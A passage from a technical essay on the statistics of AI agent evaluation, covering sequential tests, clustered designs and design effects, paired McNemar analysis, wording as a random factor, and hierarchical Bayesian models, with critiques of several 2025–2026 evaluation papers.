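Sequential tests set their thresholds so that evaluators can check the results after every run without inflating the error rate. Bhardwaj's testing tool AgentAssay uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an agent should succeed 90% of the time, and the evaluator wants to catch a fall to 80%. After each run, the test divides the probability of the results so far at an 80% success rate by their probability at 90%, and takes the logarithm. A success changes the logarithm by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and a failure by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69, so one failure cancels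 about six successes.

AgentAssay declares a pass when the total falls to −2.25, declares a fail when it reaches +2.89, and otherwise continues testing. These limits keep the chance of failing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time near 5%, and the chance of passing one that succeeds 80% of the time near 10%. An agent can pass by succeeding on its first 20 runs or fail by failing its first five.

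Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for either agent, compared with roughly 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs. The paper's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% agent, which does not match its formula. An agent near 85% needs the most runs, about 80 on average, because the evidence doesn't support either hypothesis over the other.

The tool can return a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. If the required success rate is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the 95% interval extends from 79% to 96%. The same 90% success rate over 200 runs is a pass.

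The sequential test used 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than the fixed design's 100, because every run in every scenario succeeded. Since no success rate had fallen, the experiments show how quickly the test passes an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects regressions.

This test also compares one success rate with a fixed threshold, whereas a perturbation experiment compares two arms on the same tasks. *PACE* (2026) describes a sequential test for pairs, designed for agents that repeatedly modify themselves and must decide whether to keep each change. The test ignores pairs whose outcomes agree and treats each discordant pair as a bet. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it that the next discordant pair will favor the new version. If discordant pairs are equally likely to favor either version, the bets are fair, and the chance that the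 stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare significance at the 5% level whenever the stake reaches 20.

For a perturbation that might do harm, the evaluator would bet on breaks instead. If the evaluator bets half the stake each time, a break multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a rescue multiplies it by 0.5. Eight breaks in a row would take the stake past 20, which is enough to stop, whereas a one-sided exact test planned for a fixed number of tasks needs only five. The running example's 12 breaks and 5 rescues leave a stake of $1.5^{12} \times 0.5^5 \approx 4$, far below 20.

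That flexibility requires more tasks. Kotawala tested a similar method that allows for many possible effect sizes and can run indefinitely. On average, it needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tasks as a fixed design before it stopped. Wald's test saves runs because the evaluator commits to two specific success rates beforehand. An evaluator who can specify the effect size that matters and a maximum budget will usually do better by checking the results at a few planned points than by monitoring them indefinitely.

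The tasks should also run in random order. If the Django issues come first, an early stop gives a result about Django. The evaluator should add pairs to the analysis in the order they started, not the order they finished. Runs that get stuck tend to finish last, so if the perturbation makes the agent get stuck more often, the pairs that finish early will understate the damage.

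## Ten models and 68 cells: which unit was replicated

The sample-size formulas above count tasks, which is enough for comparing two versions of one agent. Evaluators who test several agents usually want to know how agents in general respond to a perturbation. The number of agents then limits the precision, however many tasks each one attempts. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, tested ten models, but their main significance test treats 68 results as independent.

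### Where the 68 cells came from

Zhang and Guo asked whether rewording a question changes an agent's answer more often than altering the question's presentation does. They tested ten models from seven families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, MiMo, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model worked on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), using two scaffolds. One scaffold has the model reason step by step before answering, and the other, ReAct, alternates reasoning with actions. A "cell" in this paper is one combination of model, benchmark and scaffold, not a transition cell.

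The measurement framework, AgentDiff, rewrote each question in five ways. Paraphrases and synonym swaps changed words that carry the meaning. The other three changed the presentation by reordering clauses, altering spacing and capitals, or inserting irrelevant text. All five were supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. Each cell had 20 to 50 questions, with about 11,150 rewritten questions in total.

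The outcome is whether the agent's final answer differs from its answer to the original question, so a switch between two wrong answers also counts. For each cell, Zhang and Guo took the share of answers that changed under meaning-bearing rewrites and subtracted the share that changed under presentation rewrites. After they matched the two kinds of rewrite on the amount of text altered, the difference averaged 19.69 percentage points. It was positive in 64 of the 68 cells, and a t-test on the cells gave t = 9.58.

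Crossing ten models with three benchmarks and two scaffolds gives 60 of the 68 cells. The other eight repeat some of these combinations with rewrites from a different generator, so they add no new model or benchmark.

The average also depends heavily on the Qwen family. The 48 cells outside it average 11.10 points, for a total of 533. All 68 cells sum to 68 × 19.69 = 1,339 points, so the remaining 20 contribute 806, or about 40 each. Eight non-Qwen models with six cells each account for all 48, so the other 20 must be the 12 regular Qwen cells and the eight repeats, which presumably used Qwen models too. If so, two of the ten models supply 60% of the total.

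A Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases, and another Qwen model judged the answers. These appear to be Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, the two Qwen models among the ten. It is unclear whether this contributed to the 40-point average.

### Design effects and few clusters

Results that share a model form a cluster. With $k$ results per cluster and correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance of the overall average grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$, the same factor that multiplied Kotawala's sample size by 31.5. Statisticians call it the design effect. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call it the Moulton factor in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists.

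AgentDiff's published mean of 19.69 and t of 9.58 imply a standard error of 2.06 points and a standard deviation between cells of 17 points (a variance of about 287). The difference between the Qwen average of 40 and the average of 11 for the other models accounts for about 177 of that variance, or roughly 60%, so the correlation between cells of the same model is probably around 0.6. With 6.8 cells per model, the design effect is 1 + 5.8 × 0.6 ≈ 4.5. By this rough estimate, the 68 cells carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, and t falls to about 4.5.

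With ten models, the 95% interval should use the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives roughly 10 to 30 points. Even this may be too narrow, because models from the same family probably share training data and tendencies. If the seven families are the units, and the other six all average 11.1 points, the mean is 15.3 and the interval runs from about 5 to 25. The actual interval would be wider because those six differ, with Gemma2-9B averaging 2.9 points and Mistral-7B 11.6.

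The gap is therefore probably positive for the average model of this sort, but its size is very uncertain. The figure of 19.69 applies to a particular mix of cells in which Qwen has a weight of 29%.

Even methods that allow for clustering can be unreliable when there are few clusters. The standard error is then estimated from only a handful of cluster averages, so it is imprecise and often too small. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that cluster-robust tests can reject true null hypotheses far more often than they should. A cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. With five clusters that have normally distributed averages, its 95% interval extends about 1.75 standard errors to each side instead of the 2.78 needed, so it covers the true value only about 85% of the time.

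MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the wild cluster bootstrap, among other methods, in most cases. It fits the regression with the null hypothesis imposed, then keeps or reverses the signs of all the residuals in each cluster, and recalculates the test statistic for each new set of signs. It works better than the standard formula in many settings, but it is still limited by the number of clusters. Ten clusters allow 1,024 patterns of signs, and five allow only 32.

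### Nested groups, crossed groups and things that never varied

Rewrites are nested in questions because each rewrite belongs to exactly one question. Resampling whole questions, with all their rewrites, accounts for the correlation among those rewrites. Models and benchmarks are crossed because every model attempts every benchmark. Grouping the results by model therefore accounts for correlation within each model's results but misses correlation between models, which can arise when a confusing question leads several of them to answer wrongly.

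If $M$ models all attempt the same $Q$ questions once, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{MQ},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_Q^2$ the variance between questions and $\sigma_E^2$ everything else. An analysis that treats all $MQ$ results as independent divides all three variances by $MQ$. Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms but does nothing about the first.

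The formula leaves out whatever stayed the same throughout the experiment. Nearly all the AgentDiff cells share one paraphrase generator and one judge. If that judge is more likely to miss a change to the question when a paraphrase causes it than when a formatting error does, those cells are all biased in the same direction, and no form of clustering can reveal the bias.

The kinds of rewrite are also a small sample, with only two examples to support a general claim about meaning-bearing changes and three to support one about presentation changes. Even if both meaning-bearing rewrites had changed more answers than the other three, two rewrites picked at random from the five would rank in the top two one time in ten. The experiment would need more kinds of rewrite to fix this, because adding models wouldn't help.

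### What the paper's own stress tests tested

Zhang and Guo list a nonsignificant wild cluster bootstrap among the tests that their result failed. The bootstrap tested whether the gap varies with the benchmark, the agent's accuracy and the scaffold. It didn't test the average gap of 19.69 points. With the ten models as clusters, the p-values were 0.165 for the type of benchmark and 0.126 for accuracy. The regression's intercept had a p-value of 0.108, but it is the predicted gap for a step-by-step agent that never gets a MATH problem right, rather than the average gap.

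The regression also can't have been fitted to the 68 cells behind the headline gap. When a least-squares fit has an intercept, its predictions have the same average as the data. The published coefficients predict at most −2.5 + 4.3 + 11.5 = 13.3 points, even for a cell at 100% accuracy, so the cells in the regression must average less than that. Another analysis uses 28 cells from the "original panel", and 14 of them have a gap of zero or less, compared with only four of the 68 headline cells. Some of these results may come from an earlier set of measurements. Until someone reconciles them, the regression provides little evidence about the headline gap.

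The hierarchical bootstrap also tested a different outcome, how many of an agent's later steps change after it leaves its original path. It resampled models, then cells within each model, then questions within each cell. On GSM8K, meaning-bearing rewrites changed 0.38 more steps than presentation rewrites. A t-test on cells gave p = 0.0065, while the hierarchical bootstrap gave p = 0.035 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.87 steps for the difference. The other two benchmarks showed no clear difference.

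To check the generator's effect, Zhang and Guo compare paraphrases from three generators on the same eight cells. The cells kept roughly the same ranking when a larger Qwen model replaced the original one (rank correlation 0.71) but not when a MiMo model did (0.14). They conclude that changing the generator's family destroys the ranking. Eight cells are too few to support that conclusion, because the approximate 95% intervals are 0.0 to 0.9 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Zhang and Guo also didn't repeat the comparison with new paraphrases from the same generator, which would show how much the ranking changes without a change of generator. The average gap under each generator would be more useful than the ranking for assessing the headline claim.

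A second judge, from the MiMo family, agreed only moderately with the Qwen judge (Cohen's kappa 0.50). On a subsample with about 40 decisions per cell, the gap under the second judge was positive in 20 of 36 cells. That is close to an even split, but with so few decisions per cell, noise would often hide a modest gap.

The most informative check is a test of a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 questions per cell. Its gap averaged 0.84 points over the six comparable cells, four of which were positive, compared with about 40 points for the Qwen cells in the main panel. Zhang and Guo attribute the smaller gap to the model's ability, since presentation rewrites changed few of its answers, and they say the result replicates the direction of the gap but not its size. Even the claim about direction is generous, because a model with no true gap would show a positive one in at least four of six independent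 cells about a third of the time.

The new model also provided a test of the prediction that the gap appears mainly when capable models work on suitable benchmarks. Adding the new cells to the old ones raised the p-value from 0.0006 to 0.00096, so the new data slightly weakened the evidence.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the gap grows steadily with accuracy, that it depends on whether a problem has several routes to its solution, and that meaning-bearing rewrites make agents diverge earlier and correct themselves less often. The May 2026 version withdraws all of these claims. On the new model, Qwen2.5-14B, meaning-bearing rewrites made the agent diverge slightly later (p = 2 × 10⁻¹³). Because that p-value comes from 1,800 runs of a single model, it is strong evidence about Qwen2.5-14B but very weak evidence about other models.

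### One original run shared by both kinds of rewrite

The experiment has no rerun control, so nobody knows how often these agents would have changed their answers without any rewriting. This matters less for the gap between the two rates than for the rates themselves. Both rates compare against the same original run, so if neither kind of rewrite had any effect, both would equal the rerun rate and the gap would be zero.

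Run noise can still shrink the gap. Suppose that answers are simply right or wrong and that runs are independent. Let $p_0$ be the success probability on the original question, $p_m$ the probability after a meaning-bearing rewrite and $p_s$ the probability after a presentation rewrite. The difference between the two flip rates is then

$$(1-2p_0)(p_m-p_s).$$

Run noise alone can't create a gap, because the gap is zero whenever $p_m = p_s$. But if paraphrasing lowers the success rate by 20 points more than reformatting does, the gap is 18 points at $p_0 = 0.95$, 8 points at $p_0 = 0.7$, and zero at $p_0 = 0.5$. Comparisons between models therefore need reruns, because the same difference in success produces a larger gap in a steadier agent. The larger gap suggested for capable models could partly reflect their steadiness, since an agent that is right 95% of the time varies little between runs.

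### One vote per issue in the repair-agent study

Smytzek and colleagues handled a similar problem more carefully. They ran five bug-fixing agents, each with two models, on 300 software issues with and without a diagnosis. They used a separate McNemar test for each of the ten agent-model combinations, with the issues as the units.

The totals over all agents are harder to test because the 1,500 pairs from five agents on 300 issues are not independent. A diagnosis that gives away the cause may turn an issue into a success for several agents at once. Smytzek and colleagues therefore counted each issue only once. They used a sign test to compare the number of issues that more agents fixed with the diagnosis to the number that fewer agents fixed. The sign test uses the same coin-toss distribution as McNemar's test. All twelve tests, ten for single agents and two for the totals, were significant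 after a Bonferroni correction. The weakest result, 31 rescued issues against 6 broken ones, has a corrected p of about 0.0005.

A sign test doesn't account for how many agents changed their result, so an issue that all five agents newly fixed counts the same as one that only one agent newly fixed. A permutation test that reverses the sign of each issue's total would use the number of agents and still keep each issue's results grouped together.

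With the commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised the share of fixed issues by 22.4 points, from 48.5% to 70.9%. The paper computes an interval for this increase by resampling issues. The table compares it with intervals calculated from the paper's counts for three other choices of unit.

| Unit | Number | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of attempts | 1,500 | 20.0 to 24.8 |
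| Issues, as published | 300 | 19.6 to 25.2 |
| Software projects, equally weighted | 12 | 16.6 to 27.0 |
| Agents | 5 | 4.5 to 40.3 |

The published interval is only slightly wider than the one that treats all pairs as independent. Squaring the ratio of their widths gives a design effect of about 1.4, so with five agents per issue, the correlation within an issue is about 0.1. The diagnosis helped different agents on largely different issues.

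The interval over issues is right for predicting what these five agents would do with new issues from the same source. The last row is for someone who wants to give diagnoses to a sixth agent. Its interval is wide because there are only five agents and their gains ranged from 10 to 45 points. It is also only a rough guide, because the team picked the agents to be structurally different and not at random.

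Django and SymPy supply 191 of the 300 issues, but the gain was not limited to those two projects. With Haiku, the success rate rose in all 12 projects. With Qwen3.5, the other model, it rose in 11 and stayed the same in one.

Repeating the runs tested only whether the result came from a lucky run, and it did not. The team compared every run with the diagnosis to every run without it, and all 55 comparisons were significant. This check mattered because two runs of the same agent with nothing changed disagreed on between 12 and 73 issues. The 55 comparisons aren't independent confirmations, though, because three runs in each arm produce nine comparisons from only six runs, and all of them use the same 300 issues.

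### Five seeds that change both questions and wording

Another option is to repeat the whole sampling procedure. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to typing errors and to transcribed speech. Despite the word "Agents" in the title, the tasks are single questions and no model uses tools. Five models answered questions from six benchmarks, and the team repeated the experiment with five seeds. Each seed determined which 200 questions the models received and how a language model reworded them as speech.

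For each model and benchmark, the team calculated the change in accuracy once per seed, then formed a t interval from the five values. The interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, because a spread estimated from only five values is imprecise. Casual speech, full of hesitations and false starts, lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points on average. Of the 30 intervals, 21 lay entirely below zero and one entirely above.

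Each seed changes both the questions and the wording, so the interval includes both kinds of variation. It applies to this model with other questions from the same benchmark and other transcripts from the same rewriter. For HumanEval, however, every seed used all 164 problems, so the interval covers new wordings of those problems but not new problems.

None of these intervals covers new models. Some of the paper's other tests combine the five models and five seeds into 25 cells and treat them as independent, as the AgentDiff t-test does. In one of them, hitting a neighboring key does 0.55 points less damage than typing a random letter (t = 2.37, p < 0.05). If the five seeds of a model have a correlation of just 0.08, the design effect is 1.32 and the result is no longer significant. The models also share the same transcripts and questions within each seed, so the cells are correlated within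 seeds as well as within models. Because the difference is so small, the evidence that neighboring-key errors do less damage is weak.

Hu and colleagues included a rerun control. Scoring the same clean questions twice flipped 7.5% of the answers, even though the models always chose the most probable token.

### Wordings as a random sample

An evaluator who tests whether a warning makes an agent more careful has to choose a wording, and the result depends on both the warning's content and its wording. If the claim is about warnings of this kind, the wording is a sampled unit, like a task or a model, and an experiment with 500 tasks and one wording has a sample of only one wording.

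Paraphrasing each task separately, as AgentDiff does, is less of a problem. The wordings are then nested in tasks, so adding tasks also adds wordings. A phrase in the system prompt is different because it affects every task in the arm. Suppose success rates under equivalent wordings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and each arm has its own $m$ wordings. Wording alone then contributes $2\sigma_w^2/m$ to the variance of the net effect, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For the 8B tool-calling model in the noise-floor audit, the four wordings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Using one wording per arm would add a standard error of about 1.1 points, which would hide a half-point effect even on a very large benchmark.

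*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows how badly this can distort significance tests. It studies surveys in which a language model plays many shoppers, each responding to two product messages. The usual analysis calculates each shopper's preference and applies a sign test, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. Both tests treat the shoppers as independent, but a phrase that makes the model's responses more favorable will tend to sway all the shoppers in the same direction.

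To measure the false alarm rate, Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of a request to buy sneakers, such as "I want to buy some new sneakers", into two halves. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant preference is a false alarm. With 50 shoppers, the sign test at a nominal 5% level raised a false alarm in 31% to 72% of the trials, depending on the model and the numbers of wordings and repeats. This range excludes one model that answered yes to everything. With ten shoppers, the rate was never above 32%. Adding shoppers makes a difference that comes from a few phrases more likely to be significant.

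To fix this, they treat each wording as the unit. For each wording $j$, the evaluator averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and repeats to get one number, $d_j$. The evaluator then tests the average of these numbers by randomly flipping their signs, as Kübler and colleagues did with the differences for single tasks. On the sneaker data with 50 shoppers, this test had a false positive rate of 2% to 8%.

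The same test works for agents, with tasks in place of shoppers and the two arms in place of the two messages. It needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because the exact p-value with five wordings, as with five discordant pairs, can't fall below 0.0625. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five wordings, in up to 67% of trials when the products differed. This is presumably because they estimate the p-value from a random sample of sign patterns, and the estimate sometimes falls below 0.05 by chance. Using all 32 patterns would avoid this.

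With 50 shoppers and one of the Mistral models, using 20 wordings with five repeats each detected a real difference between sneakers and boots every time, while using five wordings with 20 repeats each detected it 49% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from avoiding the limit on the p-value, but it is still sensible to spread the same number of calls over more wordings, for the same reason that more tasks are better than more repeats.

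Using the same wordings in both arms can remove much of the problem. In Helm and Priebe's formal model, a wording shifts both messages by the same amount, and the shift cancels when the messages are equivalent. The inflation in the sneaker data arises because the two halves contain different phrases. An evaluator testing a new tool can therefore run both arms under the same six or more versions of the system prompt and pair the results by version. When the perturbation is text that only one arm receives, such as a warning, the arms can't share its wording, so it needs several independently written versions.

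A Mistral model wrote the 50 sneaker requests, so they sample only the wordings that model tends to produce. Several are nearly identical, while others ask for running shoes or "stylish sneakers". Adding requests from a second model, or some phrases from real users, would broaden the population of wordings more than generating another 50 with the same model.

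## Repeated attempts at the same tasks: hierarchical models

Averaging each task's runs shows how large a perturbation's effect is overall, but not which tasks it affected or how much the effect varies between them. A hierarchical model estimates all of this together. It gives each task its own parameters, modeled as draws from a shared distribution that is estimated from the same data. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) fits such a model to repeated attempts at the benchmarks AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. AIME 2025 consists of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon tests agents on work that crosses several applications, such as finding overdue support tickets in a database and emailing the managers responsible.

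### Ability minus difficulty

Buran and Čadek start from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It works with the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, so a success probability of 75% means odds of 3. For agent $a$ and task $i$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ai}}{1-p_{ai}} = \theta_a - \delta_i,$$

where $\theta_a$ is the agent's ability and $\delta_i$ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. With an advantage of 1 it passes 73% of the time, and with an advantage of 2 it passes 88%.

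The model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. Real agents have particular strengths, so a weak agent may always pass a task that a stronger one always fails. Buran and Čadek allow for this with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. In its usual form,

$$p_{ai} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu_{ai},\ \kappa(1-\mu_{ai})\big),$$

where $\mu_{ai}$ is the Rasch prediction and $\kappa$, the concentration parameter, controls how closely the actual probabilities cluster around it. The number of passes in $m$ runs then has a beta-binomial distribution, with variance

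$$m\,\mu(1-\mu)\left[1 + \frac{m-1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

The bracket is a design effect, with the runs of one task as the cluster and a correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$ between them.

Suppose the Rasch prediction is 50%, $\kappa$ is 2, and each task gets five runs. If every such task had a 50% success probability, the agent would pass all five runs or none of them on 6% of tasks. Under the beta-binomial model, every count from 0 to 5 is equally likely, so this would happen on 33% of tasks. The variance is 2.3 times as large as it would be if every task had a 50% success probability, and the standard error is 1.5 times as large.

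The beta-binomial version fitted the data markedly better on both benchmarks. It hardly changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation at least 0.995), which makes sense because $\kappa$ mainly affects how far results scatter around the predictions. But Buran and Čadek found that standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty, so an evaluator using them could see a clear difference between two agents when the evidence for one is weak.

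Repeated evaluations are reported to vary more than binomial sampling predicts. Independent runs of one agent on one task under constant conditions can't produce this excess, so it must come from strengths and weaknesses that the Rasch model misses, or from something the runs share, such as an overloaded server. A single parameter $\kappa$ combines the two sources, but using more tasks only averages out an agent's particular strengths. To deal with a bad server, the runs need to be spread over several launches.

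### HiBayES and 11,650 agent runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar variation in agent runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces the institute's framework and software for hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each parameter and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior.

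The team tested four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, with about ten runs per task and setting. Two of the AI models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one, as measured by WAIC, which estimates accuracy on new data. Both statistical models include a term for each task, so the improvement comes from giving each combination of AI model, task and effort its own success probability.

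Luettgau and colleagues also take the comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the beta-binomial model with an effort term outperformed a null model without one. But the null model was binomial, so the difference could be due to the missing effort term or to the different distribution. The estimated effects of effort are better evidence. They were positive for o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

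They also argue that conventional standard errors are too narrow, because the error bars are shorter than the model's 95% intervals. But those bars extend only one standard error to each side, so they would be about half as long as a 95% interval even if the standard errors were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right. With this much data, the choice of method hardly changes the 95% interval, which is 44% to 50% with the ordinary method and 44% to 49% with the hierarchical model.

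### Adding the perturbation

For one agent in two arms, the model becomes

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{1-p_i(x)} = \alpha_i + (\beta + b_i)\,x,$$

where $x$ is 0 in the baseline arm and 1 in the perturbed arm. The task's level, $\alpha_i$, is its log-odds of success in the baseline arm. The average effect is $\beta$, and $b_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s effect and that average. The model usually assumes that the $b_i$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the perturbation shifts every task equally on the log-odds scale.

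With several agents and wordings, the right-hand side grows to

$$\alpha_i + \theta_a + u_w + (\beta + b_i + c_a + d_w)\,x.$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $u_w$ are the effects of the agent and the wording in both arms, while $c_a$ and $d_w$ let the perturbation's effect vary by agent and wording. If only the perturbed arm contains the wording, as with a warning, $u_w$ drops out. The evaluator can also split the agent term, as *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) does by using separate terms for a coding agent's language model and scaffold. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) includes sensitivity to perturbations in the model it uses to infer ability.

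Related tasks also need a group term. If the groups aren't known in advance, a model can infer them from the text. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray cluster prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and report 4% to 73% lower error on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts.

Each of these terms needs enough examples to estimate a spread. With only two agents, the estimated variation between agents depends mostly on the prior, however many runs each agent makes.

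### Partial pooling

Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five baseline runs and one of five perturbed runs, a drop of 40 percentage points. Even if the perturbation had no effect, a task with a 50% success probability would show a gap of 40 points or more, in either direction, about a third of the time.

A prior makes such estimates less extreme. A Beta(2,2) prior in each arm acts like four imaginary runs, two of which pass. The baseline estimate becomes (3 + 2)/(5 + 4), or 56%, and the perturbed estimate becomes (1 + 2)/(5 + 4), or 33%. The estimated loss shrinks from 40 to 22 percentage points. The posterior probability that the perturbation lowered this task's success probability is 84%.

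In a hierarchical model, the prior comes from the other tasks. The estimate for each task then lies between its own raw result and the average effect, which statisticians call partial pooling. Let $v$ be the mean within-task variance, $t^2$ the variance of the effect across tasks, and $m$ the number of runs per arm. As a rough guide, the model keeps a fraction

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + 2v/m}$$

of a task's departure from the average effect. For the values used earlier for coding agents, $v = 0.11$ and $t^2 = 0.01$, five runs give a fraction of 19%. If the average effect is zero, the 40-point loss shrinks to about 7 points, so the Beta(2,2) prior was too weak for an agent like this. If the average effect is a loss of 5 points, the estimate for this task is a loss of 11.5.

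Separate priors in each arm can distort the overall result. Beta(2,2) pulls every success rate toward 50%, so with five runs per task it would shrink a 10-point loss across the whole benchmark to 5.6 points. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use an independent beta prior for each prompt, which they call a practical starting point. This works well with many runs per prompt, but with one run per prompt and a flat prior, an agent that passed 90% of prompts would get an estimated average of 63%. A hierarchical prior largely avoids this because it estimates the average from the data.

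### From log-odds to percentage points

Few readers can judge whether an effect of −1 on the log-odds scale is large. To convert it to a net effect, the evaluator calculates both success probabilities for every task and averages the differences:

$$\text{net effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_i+\beta+b_i) - \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_i)\right],$$

where $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The software represents the posterior as thousands of random draws of the parameters. Repeating the calculation for each draw gives an interval for the net effect on these tasks. For new tasks, the evaluator also draws new values of $\alpha_i$ and $b_i$ from their estimated distributions.

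The same effect on the log-odds changes the success rate by different amounts, depending on the starting rate. An effect of −1 lowers a 50% success rate to 27% but a 95% rate only to 87%. A perturbation with this effect may therefore lower a weak agent's success rate by 23 percentage points and a strong agent's by 8.

The average effect can have opposite signs on the two scales. Suppose one task's success rate falls from 99% to 90% and another's rises from 40% to 60%. The log-odds change by −2.4 and +0.8, an average of −0.8, while the success rate rises by an average of 5.5 points. The first task has more weight on the log-odds scale because its failures became ten times as common. A company that cares about how many jobs get done should use the average change in points, but the tenfold increase matters more if rare failures do serious damage.

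### What one run per arm cannot reveal

With one run per arm, the data form a 2 × 2 table whose four shares add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. The model for one agent has at least four parameters: the mean and spread of the task levels, the average effect $\beta$, and the spread of effects $\tau$. The data therefore can't determine them all.

Switching from log-odds to percentage points doesn't help, because the formula for the mean squared effect needs reruns in both arms.

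In the running example, with 12 broken and 5 rescued pairs out of 100, the perturbation might have lowered every task's success probability by exactly 7 points, or it might have completely reversed the outcome of 17 tasks and had no effect on the others. So the standard deviation of the per-task effects could be anything from 0 to 41 points.

Bayesian software will still produce an estimate of $\tau$ from such data, but the estimate depends on the prior and on the assumed shape of the distributions. Similarly, on GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without reasoning, yet their model returned an effect of reasoning effort for both, centered near zero. Those estimates come from the prior, since the data contain no variation in effort for either model.

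The beta-binomial formula shows the same limit, because the bracket containing $\kappa$ equals 1 when $m = 1$. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) similarly points out that a single trial per prompt mixes random variation between runs with real departures from the Rasch model's predictions, and that repeated trials separate them.

### McNemar's test as a regression

One run per arm is enough to estimate $\beta$ if the effect is the same for every task on the log-odds scale. For a discordant pair with independent runs,

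$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{discordant}) = \frac{p_0(1-p_1)}{p_0(1-p_1) + (1-p_0)p_1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

The task's level $\alpha_i$ cancels, so the evaluator needn't assume anything about how difficulty varies. Conditional logistic regression uses this to estimate $\beta$ from the discordant pairs alone. The estimated odds ratio for failure, $e^{-\beta}$, is the number of broken pairs divided by the number of rescued pairs, which is 12/5, or 2.4, in the running example. The standard error of its logarithm is $\sqrt{1/12+1/5} = 0.53$, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 0.85 to 6.8.

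Testing whether $\beta$ is zero gives McNemar's test. Its chi-squared version is the score test, a standard large-sample test, and its exact version is the coin-toss calculation.

An ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each task overestimates the odds ratio here. Because it estimates 100 intercepts from two runs each, it gives the square of the correct odds ratio, 5.76 instead of 2.4. Ignoring the tasks and comparing the overall success rates, 62% and 55%, gives an odds ratio of 1.3. This correctly describes the difference between the overall rates but understates the change in odds on a typical task.

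Conditional logistic regression also works with repeated runs, by conditioning on each task's total number of passes. It still assumes that the perturbation changes the log-odds of passing by the same amount for every task. If the effects vary, its usual standard errors are too small for claims about new tasks, like those from a pooled McNemar table.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

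Luettgau and colleagues propose comparing two models by each model's 95% credible interval. They treat the models as different if the intervals don't overlap and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Partial overlap is inconclusive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap.

Requiring that two 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict. If the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, their difference must exceed 2.77 times its standard error (a p-value of about 0.006) instead of 1.96 times. An experiment designed for 80% power would have only 51% under this rule.

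Checking whether separate confidence intervals overlap loses even more power when the data are paired. Suppose a perturbation breaks 14 of 100 tasks and rescues two, so the success rate falls from 62% to 50%. The separate intervals, 52% to 72% and 40% to 60%, overlap considerably, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.004 and the paired interval for the net effect runs from about −19 to −5 points.

A more serious flaw in the equivalence rule is that two models are more likely to count as equivalent when one of them has few runs. If one model passes 5 of 10 runs and another passes 700 of 1,000, their 95% intervals with a flat prior are about 23% to 77% and 67% to 73%. The second interval lies entirely inside the first, so the models count as equivalent, although the second model's advantage could be anywhere from about −7 to +47 percentage points.

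The evaluator should calculate the difference within each posterior draw and use the interval for that difference. To claim equivalence, the evaluator must show that the interval lies within a margin fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, takes this approach, pairing results by item and comparing the interval for the difference with a region of practical equivalence.

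### Priors, zero counts and model checks

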